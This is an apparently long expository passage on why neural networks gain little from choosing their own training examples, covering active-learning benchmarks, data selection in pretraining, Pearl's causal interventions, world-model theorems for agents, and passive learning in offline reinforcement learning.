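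Children meet some of these conditions in simple games. They seem to consider few rules at a time, and when one of those rules is right, a handful of well-chosen examples can identify it. When none is right, choosing examples stops helping, as seems to happen with categories that depend on a combination of features. Children can't rely on repeating a question, though, because a parent who is mistaken will give the same wrong answer each time.

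By contrast, a large neural network can represent so many rules that a good one is probably among them, but it can also memorise single exceptions. For almost any example, some version of the network differs from the others only on that example. That makes the star number enormous, so the theory guarantees no exponential saving. The network may still do better than this worst case, because training doesn't favour arbitrary exceptions. But its uncertainty estimates are rough, and *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) found that the gains from choosing examples were inconsistent across models and tasks. Theorems about single labels also don't cover actions that change which examples come next. Those actions need separate bounds.

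The advantage of choosing examples is therefore real, but its size depends on the problem. Two checks can help show whether to expect it. Asking several people the same questions independently shows how often their answers split almost evenly. Labelling a few hundred random examples as well as the chosen ones shows whether the learner has stopped choosing examples from an area where it is wrong. If its rule makes many more mistakes on the random examples than the chosen ones suggested, the right rule may not be among its candidates.

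## Why neural networks gain little from choosing their own examples

Unlike a learner looking for a cut-off, a neural network cannot keep track of every rule that still fits its data. It does output a probability for each possible label, and methods that let a network choose its own examples usually use those probabilities as a guide to what it has yet to learn.

### How a network picks examples

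Suppose a conservation group has 100,000 photos from cameras in a wood and can pay for 5,000 labels, each "cat", "dog" or "fox". A volunteer labels 500 random photos, and the network trains on them. The network then computes the probability of each label for the other 99,500 photos, and a selection rule uses these probabilities to pick the next 500 for the volunteer. The network trains again on the larger set, and the cycle repeats until the money runs out.

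Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the network's highest and second-highest probabilities for a photo. The least confidence rule picks the photos with the lowest $p_1$, and the margin rule picks those with the smallest gap $p_1-p_2$. The entropy rule picks those with the highest $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, which is large when the probability is spread evenly over the labels. These rules can pick different photos. Suppose the network gives one photo 50% for cat, 48% for dog and 2% for fox, and another photo 40%, 30% and 30%. Least confidence and entropy pick the second photo, while margin picks the first, because its top two labels are almost tied.

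Other rules compare several networks, which may differ only in their random starting weights or in the sample of labelled photos they trained on, and pick the photos on which the networks disagree most. This distinguishes two cases that can't be told apart from a single network's output. If five networks all give a blurred photo 50% for cat and 50% for dog, the photo may be unreadable, and training on its label would help little. If two networks confidently classify it as a cat and three as a dog, at least two of them are wrong, and a label would help.

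Diversity rules choose photos unlike the labelled ones, without using the probabilities. The core-set rule, for example, repeatedly picks the photo farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour, measuring distance between the network's internal representations of the images.

All these rules have to beat random selection, in which the volunteer labels 5,000 random photos. A fair test gives both methods the same number of labels and also counts the computing, the volunteer's waiting time, and the work of tuning the network and finding a rule that works. Lowell and colleagues point out that some rule usually beats random selection on any given dataset, but the winning rule varies between datasets. The conservation group could find out which rule works on its photos only by labelling extra random photos for comparison, which is the labelling the rule was supposed to save.

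### Early disappointments

Lowell and colleagues trained three learners on four collections of short texts, such as film reviews to be sorted into positive and negative. The learners were a support vector machine, a simple method that works from word counts, and two neural networks, a CNN that processes short runs of words and an LSTM that processes a text word by word. Each learner started with a random 2.5% of the texts and then chose more based on its own uncertainty, until it had labels for a fifth of them. They ran the experiment ten times and compared the results with those from random samples of the same size.

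Texts the learners chose beat random texts in 17 of 24 comparisons and lost in six. Every difference was under two percentage points.

Lowell and colleagues then trained each learner on the texts that another had picked, which makes it a yoked learner, like the kitten in the gondola. These learners did worse than learners with random texts in 27 of 48 comparisons and better in 20. The LSTM had the most trouble. Its accuracy after labels for a fifth of the texts was:

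| Task | Random texts | LSTM's own picks | CNN's picks | Support vector machine's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 67.2% | 67.0% | 65.8% | 65.1% |
| Statements: objective or subjective | 86.7% | 87.6% | 85.8% | 86.3% |
| Questions: which of six topics | 71.5% | 73.3% | 71.0% | 72.7% |
| Product reviews: positive or negative | 68.0% | 66.3% | 66.5% | 66.6% |

As with Ana and Ben, Ben learns little about his own idea from mushrooms that test Ana's. This matters in practice because labelled data often outlasts the model that picked it. The problem did not appear in every task. When the learners had to find the names of people, places and organisations in text, selected sentences never gave worse results than random ones, whichever learner had picked them. The largest gain was 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

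Other researchers suspected that selection rules had looked good because the networks trained on random examples were poorly set up. In 2019 Mittal and colleagues re-implemented recent rules for classifying images and trained every network with standard aids, such as altered copies of each image and a way to learn from unlabelled images. All the networks improved greatly, but those that chose their examples barely beat those that did not. In 2020 Munjal and colleagues tested different kinds of rules under identical conditions and found inconsistent gains over random selection. The gains became marginal or disappeared under strong regularisation, techniques that keep a network from memorising its training set.

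In 2023 Ren and colleagues tested how well rules for choosing examples work when they can't be tuned first. They varied only the size of the pool from which each batch came. Eight of the eleven rules sometimes did worse than random selection. The other three, which all used diversity, always did slightly better.

### Tests since 2025

In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why the literature still contained many contradictory recommendations. They ran 28 implementations of selection rules, including random selection, on 92 datasets with three kinds of learner. They also varied the batch size, the starting examples and the split between training and test data. The more than 4.6 million combinations took about 3.6 million hours of processor time.

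Overall, only the margin rules beat random selection. On most datasets the rules differed by less than one percent, and no rule did well on all of them. Details of the software sometimes mattered more than the rule. The results of two implementations of one rule, QUIRE, had a correlation of only 44.5%.

Gonsior and colleagues then took random subsets of their results to test whether smaller experiments would have led to the same conclusions. With fewer than about 2,000 combinations, the ranking of the rules was often quite different from the full ranking, and it became dependable at about 4,000. Five of the 17 earlier studies they list had fewer than 2,000, so some of the contradictions in the literature probably arose because the experiments were too small.

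Their own results apply mainly to small problems. The largest dataset had 20,000 examples, and the learners were a small neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They also scored any run that crashed or took too long as zero, which lowered the ranking of slow rules.

In *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether a network's uncertainty is reliable where it most needs new data. They trained networks to predict properties of materials, such as the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms, on data that excluded every compound containing fluorine. The average error was 0.036 electronvolts per atom on new compounds of familiar kinds and 1.091 on fluorine compounds, about thirty times as large. When they left out iron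 instead, the error on iron compounds was only 0.064, so those were not really unfamiliar.

They then added compounds of the missing kind to the training data, starting with the most uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they trained five copies of the network from different random starts and measured how far apart their predictions were. They also tried correcting this measure to match the errors on familiar compounds.

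For fluorine, with or without the correction, random selection matched or beat the uncertainty rule until about a fifth of the available compounds had gone into training. For iron, the best versions of the uncertainty rule were slightly ahead on average, but by less than the variation between runs. Random forests and another method built from decision trees also gained little or nothing from the uncertainty rule when predicting formation energy.

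So selection was least useful at the beginning, on unfamiliar material, where one would most want it. Dale and colleagues found that corrections made for familiar compounds often failed on unfamiliar ones. They did not manage to make the uncertainty estimates reliable for fluorine and then show that selection improved, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

The third study, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested selection in the preference tuning of language models. Models with between 1.7 and 7 billion weights wrote several answers to each question, and a second model judged which answer was better in some of the pairs. The selection rule chose the pairs to judge by first keeping the questions on which the model's answers were least predictable, then taking the pairs where the model's own implied preference was strongest. The study compared this rule with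 choosing pairs at random.

The rule gave no consistent advantage in how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before this training. The result was the same with judges from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

Selection clearly helped in one setting. When Oh and colleagues trained a 2-billion-weight Gemma model to avoid harmful answers, some runs with random pairs badly damaged the model. Its average score on seven standard tests fell by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, and the results varied greatly between runs. With selected pairs, the scores hardly changed. The selection rule therefore prevented this damage, but it did not improve the model's answers.

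Both groups of models in this experiment trained on answers they had written themselves, so the comparison measures what a model gains by choosing which of its own answers to have judged, not what it gains from having on-policy data. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion weights, and note that larger models might behave differently. Their rule is a slightly odd test of uncertainty because its second step selects pairs about which the model already has a strong preference.

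### Why the picks disappoint

Neural networks are often badly calibrated, meaning their probabilities don't match how often they are right. If a network is well calibrated, about 80% of the photos it gives an 80% chance of showing a fox do show one. If an overconfident network gives 99% to the wrong label for a photo, a rule that selects the photos the network is least sure about will not select that one.

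Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits, adding ten labels in each of 50 rounds. They distorted a network's confidence by scaling its raw scores for each image by a random amount, then used least confidence to pick images. This selected uninformative images, and the network ended up less accurate than with their proposed method. That method first selects the images where it estimates the network's probabilities to be most wrong, and uses least confidence only to break ties. They report that it beat the standard rules on several image datasets. There is reason for caution, though, because a correction based on known data did not carry over to new data for Dale and colleagues' fluorine compounds.

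A fox that sits in front of a camera for a minute may produce 40 near-identical photos. If the network is unsure about one of them, it will be unsure about all 40, and an uncertainty rule may put them all in the same batch, though one label would have been enough. Picking one photo at a time avoids this, but then the network has to retrain after every label while the volunteer waits. In Gonsior and colleagues' results, the rules ranked quite differently with very large batches than with small ones.

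**Outliers and wrong labels.** A network will remain uncertain about a photo that shows only the tip of a tail, whatever else it learns, so a rule that picks the most uncertain photos is prone to the "noise-seeking" that theorists warn about. Tired volunteers are also most likely to mislabel such photos, so the rule can fill the training set with errors. Gonsior and colleagues describe an earlier study in which label errors hurt every rule tested, and no rule was less affected than the others.

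**A poor starting model.** A network makes its first picks after seeing very little data, which can make those picks bad. In Lowell and colleagues' question-sorting task, the learners started with about 120 labelled questions on six topics, probably including only two from the rarest topic. With a tenth of the questions labelled, all three learners did worse with their own picks than with random ones, but with a fifth labelled, all three did better. This fits the idea that the early picks were bad and the later ones good, although the other three tasks showed no such pattern.

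Gonsior and colleagues found that the choice of starting examples made little difference overall, but they always included at least one example of each class, which removes the worst cases. One of their datasets, which resembles a small checkerboard, shows how a bad start can persist in another version of the learning trap. If the learner's first examples come from only three of the four squares, it can draw a boundary that fits those three and keep requesting labels for points near that boundary, never sampling the fourth square. Uncertainty rules are prone to this problem, and diversity rules did much better on this dataset.

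After several rounds, the labelled photos are no longer representative of the photos from the wood. Suppose 2% of all the photos show foxes at dusk, but 30% of the labelled ones do, because the network was uncertain about them. A network trained on this sample will identify too many photos as foxes at dusk. The correction that Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford used does not work here, because a rule that always picks the most uncertain photos gives the others no chance of being labelled.

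Oh and colleagues suggest that selection gains little in preference tuning because pretraining has already supplied most of the knowledge. Tuning then mainly has to change the style of the answers, which any reasonable set of pairs can teach. They did not test this directly, for example by comparing models with more and less pretraining. Their results for Gemma fit the explanation, since selection made the most difference for one of the less robust models. If the explanation is right, choosing data helps more during pretraining, when the model still has most of its knowledge to acquire.

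### Where selection does help

Diversity rules avoid several of these problems because they do not depend on the network's confidence or fill a batch with copies. They were the only rules that never lost to random selection in Ren and colleagues' test, and Bui and colleagues cite earlier image studies in which they beat random selection. But in Gonsior and colleagues' much larger grid of experiments, diversity rules did well on some datasets but did not beat random selection overall. They are safer than uncertainty rules in some settings, but their gains are still small.

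Selection works much better in pretraining. Labels are free there, so the thing to save is computing. Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, looked for documents that separate good language models from weaker ones. They took six Llama models, made by Meta, and ranked them from worst to best by their average score on a set of tests. For each document, they calculated the error per character, $C_i$, that model $i$ made in predicting the text. The document's score is

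$$S=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}[C_i>C_j],$$

where 15 is the number of pairs among six models and $\mathbf{1}[C_i>C_j]$ is 1 if the better model of the pair also predicts the document better. A document on which this happens for 12 pairs scores 0.8. They computed the score for 900,000 documents and used the best and worst of them to train a small, fast classifier, which then sorted the rest of the collection.

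A model with a billion weights averaged 33.4% on seven tests when trained on the 30 billion tokens that the classifier ranked highest. The same model averaged 28.1% when trained on 30 billion randomly chosen tokens and 31.3% when trained on the entire collection of 300 billion. But on a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 23.5% with the selected text and 27.6% with the full collection.

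Shum and colleagues decided how to use scores from six other models, and they finished selecting the data before training began. This produced a better fixed corpus, but the learner had no part in choosing it.

The method in Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, comes closer to letting the model choose. The developers first assemble a target set of text that they want the model to predict well. During training, the method estimates how much each new document would help with that target, given the model's current weights. For a document $x$ the estimate is

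$$u(x)=\eta\,\big\langle P\,\nabla L_V(\theta),\ \nabla \ell(x;\theta)\big\rangle,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell(x;\theta)$ is the model's error on the document and $L_V$ is its error on the target set. The step size $\eta$ and the scaling $P$ come from the training procedure. The estimate is large when the change that improves the model's predictions of the document would also improve its predictions of the target.

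Calculating this score exactly for a document takes as much computing as training on it. Fan and Jaggi therefore calculate it only for documents the model is already training on. They use the results to fit a simple formula that predicts a new document's score from a numerical summary of its text. This adds about 5.6% to the computing.

In the first experiments, the target consisted of training questions from five standard tests. A model with 124 million weights needed 7.6 times fewer tokens to match the final error of a model trained on random documents, and one with 720 million weights needed 4.7 times fewer. The error was measured on held-out questions from the same tests.

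Some earlier methods compare less favourably at equal computing time. On the smaller model, random selection took 28.8 hours of chip time and ended with an error of 3.52. After the same amount of time, MATES had an error of 3.57 and OPUS about 3.63, because they spent so much of it choosing examples. Fan and Jaggi's full runs took between 32.6 and 43.4 hours and ended with clearly lower errors than random selection. Fan and Jaggi ran each experiment only once, so they did not directly measure how much the results vary by chance.

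The developers' target was essential. When Fan and Jaggi used a sample of ordinary web documents as the target, the models did no better than with random selection. Their error on general web text was slightly higher, and their test scores were about the same. The model's current state still influenced which documents it got, but this didn't help without a specialized target.

A simpler method helps to separate the developers' contribution from the model's. It picks documents that resemble the target, using a measure of similarity that does not change as the model learns. At the most selective setting, the smaller model averaged 43.2% on eight tests after training on random documents, 46.4% after similar documents and 48.5% after documents chosen with Fan and Jaggi's method. About 60% of the improvement therefore required no information from the learner. The remaining two points are an upper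 estimate of what the model's changing state contributed, because Fan and Jaggi's score may be a better measure of usefulness than similarity.

Their method also had some of the problems seen in smaller experiments. More selective settings made the models worse at predicting general web text. In a test with six languages, about half of the available text was Chinese. The target was balanced across the languages, but at one setting the method still drew about 80% of its tokens from Chinese, and the model's predictions in the other five languages got worse. When Fan and Jaggi limited the collection to 10 billion tokens, versions that adapted slowly kept returning to the same documents until the model overfitted. Penalising previously used documents spread the training over 80% of the collection but did not improve performance on the target. Penalising documents whose effect on the weights resembled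 the recent updates worked better, which suggests that variety helps only when it teaches the model something new.

### What this says about children

In the experiments, networks that could pick their own examples from a pool usually did about as well as networks that got random examples, so there is little reason to think a network loses much when it can't pick. The large gains in pretraining came mostly from people deciding what the model should be good at and then finding suitable text.

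Children may gain more from choosing their examples than networks do, because several of the problems above come from the way networks choose. A child usually asks one question at a time, so she does not ask 500 versions of it before hearing an answer. She can also give up on a blurred photo, whereas an uncertainty rule keeps selecting similar photos. Other problems may well affect children too. The boy who avoids all dogs, for example, has a distorted sample.

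But none of these studies included children, so they cannot show that children choose better than networks do. In the worm game, children did pick from a pool, and their gain was as modest as most of the networks' gains, though the game was easy.

The larger difference is that children can often create new examples instead of picking from a pool. A child who wonders whether a stone will sink can drop it in the pond, then try a stone tied to a cork. The experiments with networks hardly test this ability, because the researchers had gathered the photos, sentences, compounds or documents beforehand. Even the language models that wrote their own answers got their questions from a fixed list. A rule for choosing among 100,000 photos cannot produce a picture of the fox's den if no camera in the wood points at it.

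## Watching the world and acting on it

A child who drops a stone into a pond creates a new example and gets better evidence about causes than she would by watching. Because she chose the stone and the moment, the drop and the splash are unlikely to share a hidden cause.

### Seeing and doing

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two things that vary. Observing $X$ and intervening on it correspond to two different probabilities:

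- $P(Y=y\mid X=x)$ is the probability that $Y$ is $y$ on the occasions when $X$ happens to be $x$.
- $P(Y=y\mid do(X=x))$ is the probability that $Y$ is $y$ if somebody sets $X$ to $x$.

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In his framework, every variable has a mechanism that sets its value from its causes. An intervention replaces the mechanism of $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) describes this as deleting every arrow into $X$ on a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

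*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses an invented drug to show how much the two probabilities can differ. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to some disease. All resistant patients survive with the drug, and 70% survive without it. Among everyone else, none survive with the drug and 30% survive without it. Resistant people usually have high blood pressure, which prompts doctors to prescribe the drug.

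In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if officials gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug looks good in the records because doctors mostly give it to resistant patients.

### Two lamps

Suppose two lamps in a hallway always light together, on half of all evenings. A timer might control lamp A, with a light sensor making lamp B follow it, or the timer might control lamp B, with the sensor on lamp A. A hidden switch might also control both.

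A camera could film the hallway for a century without helping anyone decide, because all three arrangements produce the same film. Turning each lamp on by hand does separate them:

| What controls what | Chance B is lit when someone sees A lit | Chance B is lit when someone turns A on | Chance A is lit when someone turns B on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controls B | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| B controls A | 100% | 50% | 100% |
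| A hidden switch controls both | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The 50% entries are for evenings when the other lamp does what it would have done anyway. On a dark evening, two trials are enough to tell the three cases apart.

In symbols, let $S$ be the state of the hidden switch. Then

$$P(B\mid A)=\sum_s P(s\mid A)\,P(B\mid s),\qquad P(B\mid do(A))=\sum_s P(s)\,P(B\mid s).$$

Lamp B depends only on the switch in both formulas. Seeing lamp A lit shows that the switch is on, so $P(S=\text{on}\mid A=\text{lit})$ is 1, but turning lamp A on by hand leaves the probability that the switch is on at one half.

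The switch could also control both lamps while lamp B has a sensor as well. This mixed arrangement gives the same results as the first row of the table. To detect it, someone has to turn lamp A off on a lit evening and see whether lamp B stays on.

### What watching can recover

With three or more variables, watching alone can sometimes show which variable causes which. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds when there is smoke and also when its battery is low. Smoke and low batteries are generally unrelated, but they are related among the times the alarm sounds, because if there is no smoke the battery must be low. Causal arrows can link three variables in a row in four ways, and only the arrangement in which two causes share an effect produces this pattern.

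Observation alone can't distinguish the other three ways, which *Computer-Aided Experiment Planning toward Causal Discovery in Neuroscience* gives as $X\to Y\to Z$, $X\leftarrow Y\to Z$ and $X\leftarrow Y\leftarrow Z$. In each, $X$ and $Z$ are related, but the relation disappears among cases with the same $Y$. Diagrams that observation can't distinguish form a Markov equivalence class, and observation alone can often identify only the class, not the diagram within it. For six variables there are over three million possible diagrams.

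Even this requires assumptions. One is faithfulness (discussed in *Causal discovery and inference*), which rules out two effects cancelling exactly by coincidence, as when a fertiliser feeds a crop but also feeds the surrounding weeds just enough to undo the gain. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) surveys three decades of methods for finding causal structure in observational data.

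Knowledge from outside the data can let an analyst learn more from it. Suppose an analyst of the invented drug knows that nothing except blood pressure links the doctors' decisions to a patient's chances. She can then compare patients with similar blood pressure. Among those with high blood pressure, all survive with the drug and 70% without it. Among the others, about 2% survive with the drug and 31% without it. Weighting the groups by their size gives 25% survival with the drug and 40% without, exactly what an experiment on the whole population would find. But the records alone could not confirm her assumption about the doctors' decisions.

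Bareinboim and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is always necessary. For any system, there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. Their proof generalizes the hidden switch. A single hidden variable that sets all the others can reproduce any pattern in the data, and in such a system, changing one observed variable by hand never affects another.

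Data that show no relation are ambiguous too. Suppose half of all patients take a treatment, and half recover in both the treated and untreated groups. The treatment may be useless, or a quarter of all patients may be people who would recover only if they took it, but something hidden keeps exactly those patients from taking it. In that case, treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

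This result is part of what Bareinboim and colleagues call the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. It guarantees only that some question about interventions remains open, so other causal questions may still be answerable. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only for a "meager" set of systems, a mathematical term for a negligibly small set.

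### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, count the experiments a researcher needs to find every causal link among $N$ variables. If each experiment randomises one variable, for example by coin toss, $N-1$ experiments are enough when $N$ is above two. If an experiment can randomise many variables at once, $\log_2(N)+1$ are enough, rounded down. For 1,000 variables, 999 experiments are enough in the first case and 10 in the second.

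The smaller number comes from repeated halving, as in the search for a cut-off. To determine the link between two variables, a researcher needs one experiment that randomises only one of them, and a second that randomises either only the other or neither. Randomising half the variables meets the first requirement for every pair with one variable in each half. The next experiment splits each half again.

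In the worst case, the researcher needs at least $N-1$ single-variable experiments, even when picking each one after seeing the last result. A list drawn up in advance works just as well, because the information comes from the intervention, no matter who chose it.

These counts assume no hidden common causes, feedback loops or biased samples, and perfect data from each experiment. The lamps' hidden switch breaks the first assumption. Eberhardt and colleagues only conjecture that, with hidden causes, $N$ single-variable experiments are always enough to determine the links among the observed variables. The two lamps, which took two trials, fit the conjecture.

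### Reading about other people's experiments

If an experiment that someone else planned is as informative as a learner's own, the learner could read about it instead. The sentence "I turned on lamp A and lamp B stayed dark" is enough to rule out the first row of the table. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, make this point against Pearl (2018), who listed seven tasks that systems cannot do if they learn only associations. They argue that the experimental data in a scientific paper do not become observational when a person or a language model reads the paper instead of writing it.

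The point is sound, but a report that somebody acted is not always a report of an experiment. The doctors in the drug example acted every time they wrote a prescription, but their records are misleading because they had a reason for each one. If readers also learn from the text that the doctors based their prescriptions on blood pressure, they can correct for it.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a learner can learn how to experiment from records. In their simplest experiment, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a pattern that changed every round. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then made the change that would raise a target variable most. A neural network learned to imitate the expert's recorded actions and took no actions of its own during training.

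In the training diagrams, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, the network made its own interventions on new diagrams in which D was an important influence on E. It still earned close to the highest possible reward, and it made the best choice more often than simple rules of thumb or methods based on correlations. Watching the variables without intervening was not enough to do this.

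Another version had ten variables, and a signal showed which five mattered. The network learned to experiment on just those five, including combinations it had never seen in training. By contrast, an earlier study by Kosoy and colleagues found that pure imitation did badly on a different causal task.

The last experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had only been pretrained. The model read descriptions of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and had to find out which of these properties earned a reward. It could change one object to make it unique in some way, then choose an object. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. The model could also find the third property when that was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

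This is good evidence that a model can learn a method for finding causes from a fixed corpus. But the tasks were tiny, with a handful of variables and few possible experiments, and the researchers had picked the worked examples that gave the best results on the two familiar properties. Chinchilla is also far weaker than current models, so its failure without explanations is weak evidence that they would fail too. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that have also trained by acting to learn more robust strategies.

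*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) considers data that contain no interventions. It constructs systems of $n$ variables for which a fixed amount of information answers every observational question, however large $n$ is, while answering every question about interventions takes an amount that grows like $n^2$. The paper offers this as one reason why language models reason unevenly about causes. But these systems are a worst case, and ordinary text does contain reports of interventions, so the result shows what a model could lack if those reports were missing.

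### What a capable agent must have learned

Two theorems from Google DeepMind concern what a system must already know in order to act well. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes good decisions after a wide range of changes to its surroundings, when it knows what has changed. They prove that anyone who sees all the agent's decisions could work out, at least approximately, the causal diagram of its surroundings and the probabilities that go with it.

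The proof uses the points at which an agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether lamp B is lit, and turning on lamp A by hand lights lamp B one time in five. Someone tells the agent he will turn on lamp B with probability $q$ and lamp A otherwise. The chance that B is lit is then $q+0.2(1-q)$, which passes one half at $q=0.375$. An agent that bets well will switch from "dark" to "lit" at that point, so we can calculate the one-in-five rate from the value of $q$ at which it switches. The theorem covers decisions that do not affect the outcome, as in betting, and it requires the agent to decide well after changes to any of the variables.

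Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do affect what happens next. Let $P$ be the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. Suppose an agent can pursue any sequence of up to $n$ goals and succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

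$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is one half and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.105 of $P$ for sequences of 51 goals and within about 0.011 for sequences of 5,001. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have such a model. The proof assumes that the agent can see all of its surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of them.

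The theorems show what a capable agent has learned but not how, so they are compatible with learning from a fixed corpus. In the 2025 experiment, the agent learned from recordings of random actions, and Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from it. The agent had not chosen those actions, but random actions are a form of experiment because no hidden cause influences them. The agent therefore had much better causal data than the doctors' records provide.

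The 2024 theorem also implies that if fixed training data fit several causal diagrams, no training method can make the agent reliable after every change, because that would require knowing which diagram is right. The 2025 theorem requires less causal knowledge, since an agent can achieve its goals in familiar surroundings without knowing which of two things that change together causes the other. It may need to know only when somebody alters those surroundings.

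### Questions nobody has tested

Reading can replace experimenting when somebody has already done the experiment and described it well enough. But no text describes how an electrician wired two particular lamps last week. A language model may have learned from other people's writing that the owner should turn each lamp on by hand, and it can work out the wiring once she reports what happened. It still needs her to do a new experiment after its training has ended.

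The same applies to combinations of things that people have tested only separately. If two drugs interact, trials of each one alone don't show what they do together. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 drugs. A model that has read every trial can make a reasonable guess about many of those pairs from similar drugs, but somebody has to give the two drugs together to find out whether a guess is right.

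## Learning to act from another agent's records

A record of someone else's experiment helps a learner if the learner needs that experiment. This is harder to ensure when a task takes many steps, because what the learner does at one step decides which situation it faces next. For example, a driver who turns right at a bridge needs to know about the streets on that side, which the records of a driver who always turned left don't describe.

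*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from recorded interactions, without acting during training. Each record contains a situation, the action someone took, the reward and the next situation. Hospitals and robot makers want such methods because they already have records, and because untested actions can injure a patient or break a machine. Success depends on *coverage*, the degree to which the records include the situations and actions the learner will later encounter.

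### Why an untried action can stay overrated

Many reinforcement learning systems train a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting well afterwards. For each recorded step, training moves the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. The second term is the network's own estimate, so the system learns partly from its own guesses, which researchers call bootstrapping. The policy then takes the action with the highest estimate.

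Suppose a delivery company trains such a system on one driver's records to minimize the time it takes to reach the customer. The driver always turned left at the bridge and arrived 20 minutes later. The network still estimates the time for a right turn there, based on right turns elsewhere. It estimates 12 minutes, but a locked gate would make it 35, so the trained system turns right and arrives late. A system that drove during training would also have turned right, but it would have lost 15 minutes and corrected its estimate. The offline system never tries the turn during training, so its estimate stays wrong.

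The error also spreads to places the records cover well. The depot is 10 minutes from the bridge, so the estimate at the depot should be 30 minutes. Training instead adds the 10 minutes to the lowest estimate at the bridge, 12 minutes, and gets 22.

Acting corrects only errors that make an action look too good. An action that looks too bad becomes a learning trap, like the bees that players avoided, unless the system sometimes explores. An offline learner can make neither correction, and the problem grows with the number of untried actions. If the network's estimates for ten untried turns are wrong in random directions, it probably overrates the turn that looks best.

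### Two networks and one player

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes a yoked experiment modelled on the kitten carousel. Two networks of the same design, with different random starting weights, learned an Atari game. The active network played, usually taking its highest-rated action and occasionally a random one. Both networks trained on the same batches of its recorded play, in the same order and with the same learning rule. The passive network played only in test sessions, and it did not learn from those.

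The experiment covered 57 games, with 200 million steps of play in each. The passive network generally failed to learn well from data that were sufficient for the active network. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave their highest values to different actions in more than 75% of the recorded situations, on average. Their values were similar for actions the active network normally took, but less so for other actions. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, increasingly so as training continued. It did well in a few easy games, such as Pong, which has only three actions and many moments when the choice makes no lasting difference.

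Inattention can't explain this result, though it may explain why the carried kittens learned so little, because the training procedure adjusted both networks after every batch. A more plausible explanation is that the two networks overrate different actions, much as Ana and Ben suspected different features of the same mushrooms. By playing, the active network tests the actions that it overrates, but not necessarily those that the passive network overrates.

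Ostrovski and colleagues then removed the difference in starting weights. They trained one network for part of the usual time, copied it and froze the original's weights. The original kept playing, and only the copy trained on the new data. The copy therefore started with a good policy and had unlimited data from that same policy, but its scores still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. When the copy instead trained on a fixed set of the last million recorded steps, which came from many slightly different versions of the network, its scores fell more slowly but still collapsed.

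A network can lose a skill this way because all its estimates depend on the same weights. Suppose a game has 18 actions and the frozen network acts at random on 1% of steps. Each action it doesn't favour then appears about once in 1,800 steps. Improving the estimates for favoured actions can also shift the estimates for the others, and the records contain few examples to correct them. Once the estimate for a poor action rises above the rest, the copy takes that action and reaches situations that the frozen network seldom or never met.

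### What causes the failure

One possible cause was bootstrapping, since a network that learns from its own estimates can amplify its own errors. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by training the passive network on the active network's estimates, so that both received identical targets. The passive network no longer overrated actions compared with the active one, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. They also trained a copy to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action, which involves no bootstrapping. Its predictions became accurate for the recorded play, but its performance collapsed when it chose the actions itself. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but is not its main cause.

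Coverage mattered more, since the passive network came much closer to its partner's score when the active network took random actions more often. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes ignored an action and repeated the previous one, had no substantial effect. Extra training on the same data made the passive network worse, so it wasn't merely slow to learn.

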